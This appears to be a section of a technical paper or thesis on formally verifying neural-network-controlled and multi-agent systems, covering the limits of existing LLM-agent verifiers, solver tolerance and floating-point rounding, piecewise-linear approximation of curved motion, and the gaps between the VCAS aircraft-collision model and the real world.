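As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a verification of strategic or epistemic properties of agents driven by large language models. The nearest work uses weaker logics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a verifier that checks linear temporal logic properties of an automaton for dividing tasks among robots. Another verifier, AgentVerify, checks whether properties hold on all runs or on some run. According to the survey, neither uses alternating-time temporal logic.

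*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) likewise finds no earlier research linking negotiation between such agents to strategic model checking. Its software checks individual messages while the agents run, and the paper does not claim to prove anything about all possible states.

Language models can assist in strategic verification. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses them to turn written requirements into formulas. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model generates a strategy and a model checker tests it. In both papers, the agents being verified are ordinary programmed ones.

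AgentVerify treats the language model as a source of arbitrary answers inside a finite-state machine. This avoids analysing billions of weights, and a property that holds for every possible answer also holds for the real model. For strategic properties, arbitrary answers are a cautious assumption if the language model is an opponent. If it belongs to the group Γ, however, ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ means only that some sequence of answers would bring about φ, and the formula may be true even though the model would never give those answers. The number-line example, where a broken sensor did not change the verdict, has the same weakness.

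The problem is even harder when agents have memory, and it is undecidable when they remember everything but can't see each other's states. The survey considers this the realistic case for language-model agents, since they don't observe each other's reasoning.

### Solver tolerance and rounding

The correctness theorem for VENMAS assumes exact arithmetic, but the tool computes in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. With its default tolerance, the solver also accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10^−6.

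A tolerance lets the solver accept points that slightly violate the constraints, so on its own it leads to false alarms but not false proofs. The errors can still be larger than 10^−6, because solvers usually also accept values slightly off 0 or 1 for binary variables. In the big-M encoding, the output z of a switched-off unit must satisfy z ≤ u·δ with δ = 0, where u is an upper bound on the unit's output. If u is 1,000 and the solver accepts δ = 10^−6, the unit can output 0.001, and later layers may amplify this error. Tighter bounds reduce the problem, and replaying each counterexample on the actual network exposes the false ones.

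Rounding can cause false proofs by removing real solutions. If a tool computes the bounds l and u in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a bound can come out slightly too tight, with the same effect as an M that is too small. Tools can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in the 2025 competition, accounts for floating-point errors in this sense.

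A safety margin handles several problems at once. If a proof shows that two aircraft are more than 101 feet apart, they are still more than 100 feet apart when the final altitude is off by less than a foot, and it no longer matters whether the inequality is strict.

This margin does not cover errors in a network's scores, where a tiny error can change the advisory, so the scores need their own margin. The constraints for the maximum can allow any advisory whose score is within a small η of the highest. Every choice the real system could make then stays in the program, so a proof remains valid, but there are more false alarms near the points where the advisory changes.

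### The network that actually runs

According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), even an exact verifier would not check the network that is actually deployed. The verifier analyses a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, but subtracting first gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware and software, and it may vary between runs on the same machine.

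For an ordinary network, the differences are usually tiny. The paper considers an attacker who builds a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but badly in a particular deployment. A unit that computes the sum above could trigger the bad behavior. Verifying in full precision does not help unless the deployed network also uses full precision.

A general way to include these rounding errors is to add an error variable to each unit's input. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error from adding n products in any order is at most roughly n·2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values, and this bound sets the variable's range. A VerticalCAS unit adds 45 products and a constant, so its error is at most about three millionths of that sum. A network with a hidden trigger needs huge terms that cancel, so its error ranges would also be huge and the proof would correctly fail.

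The computation must also avoid overflow and numbers too small to represent, and the extra variables loosen the bounds at every layer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap for network robustness. It also cites work on floating-point verification with mixed-integer programs, the kind of program VENMAS builds.

### Curved motion

A closer piecewise-linear approximation of curved motion makes the program larger. In a straightforward encoding, every straight piece needs its own binary variable at every step. If a modeller replaces the sine of an angle between −π and π with n straight pieces of equal width that join points on the curve, the error is at most (2π/n)²/8. This bound is 0.0123 for 20 pieces and 0.000123 for 200.

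The errors also accumulate. If each step enlarges the existing error by 20% and adds 0.0123, the total can reach 0.32 after ten steps and 2.3 after twenty.

Adding an error range to every transition, as suggested earlier for properties without a time limit, also works in these programs. If the approximation is never off by more than ε, the modeller adds a variable e with −ε ≤ e ≤ ε to the equation for each successor state. This also works for strategic formulas, because each copy of a successor state gets its own error variable.

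### The model and the world

A verdict applies only to the initial states in the program. The four sets in the VCAS[2] experiments together cover 16 feet of a 6,000-foot altitude range, with one climb rate per aircraft, one pair of advisories and one value of τ. Covering the full altitude range for that combination would take 1,500 four-foot sets. Many would be easy to check, because aircraft thousands of feet apart cannot meet within five seconds, but every other combination of climb rates and advisories needs its own checks. Larger sets would require fewer checks, but the bounds in each would be looser.

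A proof can account for some differences between the model and the world by including a safety margin. The VCAS[2] program checks the aircraft only once per second, so they might come too close between checks. Their accelerations differ by at most 23.4 ft/s², so during one second the relative altitude can stray at most 23.4/8, or just under 3 feet, from the straight line between its values at the two ends. If both values are above 103 feet, or both are below −103 feet, the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically throughout that second. A proof would need this condition to hold at every second, not only at step k.

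Similarly, a modeller can add a bounded sensor error to each input of the networks, and a proof then covers every sensor whose errors stay within the bounds.

Other gaps have no such bound. A pilot may ignore an advisory, respond late or choose an acceleration that is not on the list. The modeller can include such behaviour as extra actions, but this increases the branching that already limits the method. Any hesitation by the ownship's pilot must not count as that pilot's own choice. Otherwise ⟪own⟫X^k safe could hold only because the pilot can choose not to hesitate when it matters. The environment should decide when a delay occurs, so that the formula covers every possible delay.

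An operator can also check the model's assumptions while the system runs. A monitor would compare measured accelerations, sensor errors and response times with the ranges the model assumes and raise an alarm when one falls outside its range. Monitoring takes far less computation than a proof, but the alarm may come too late to prevent an accident. It also works only for assumptions that someone has written down and that the system can measure.
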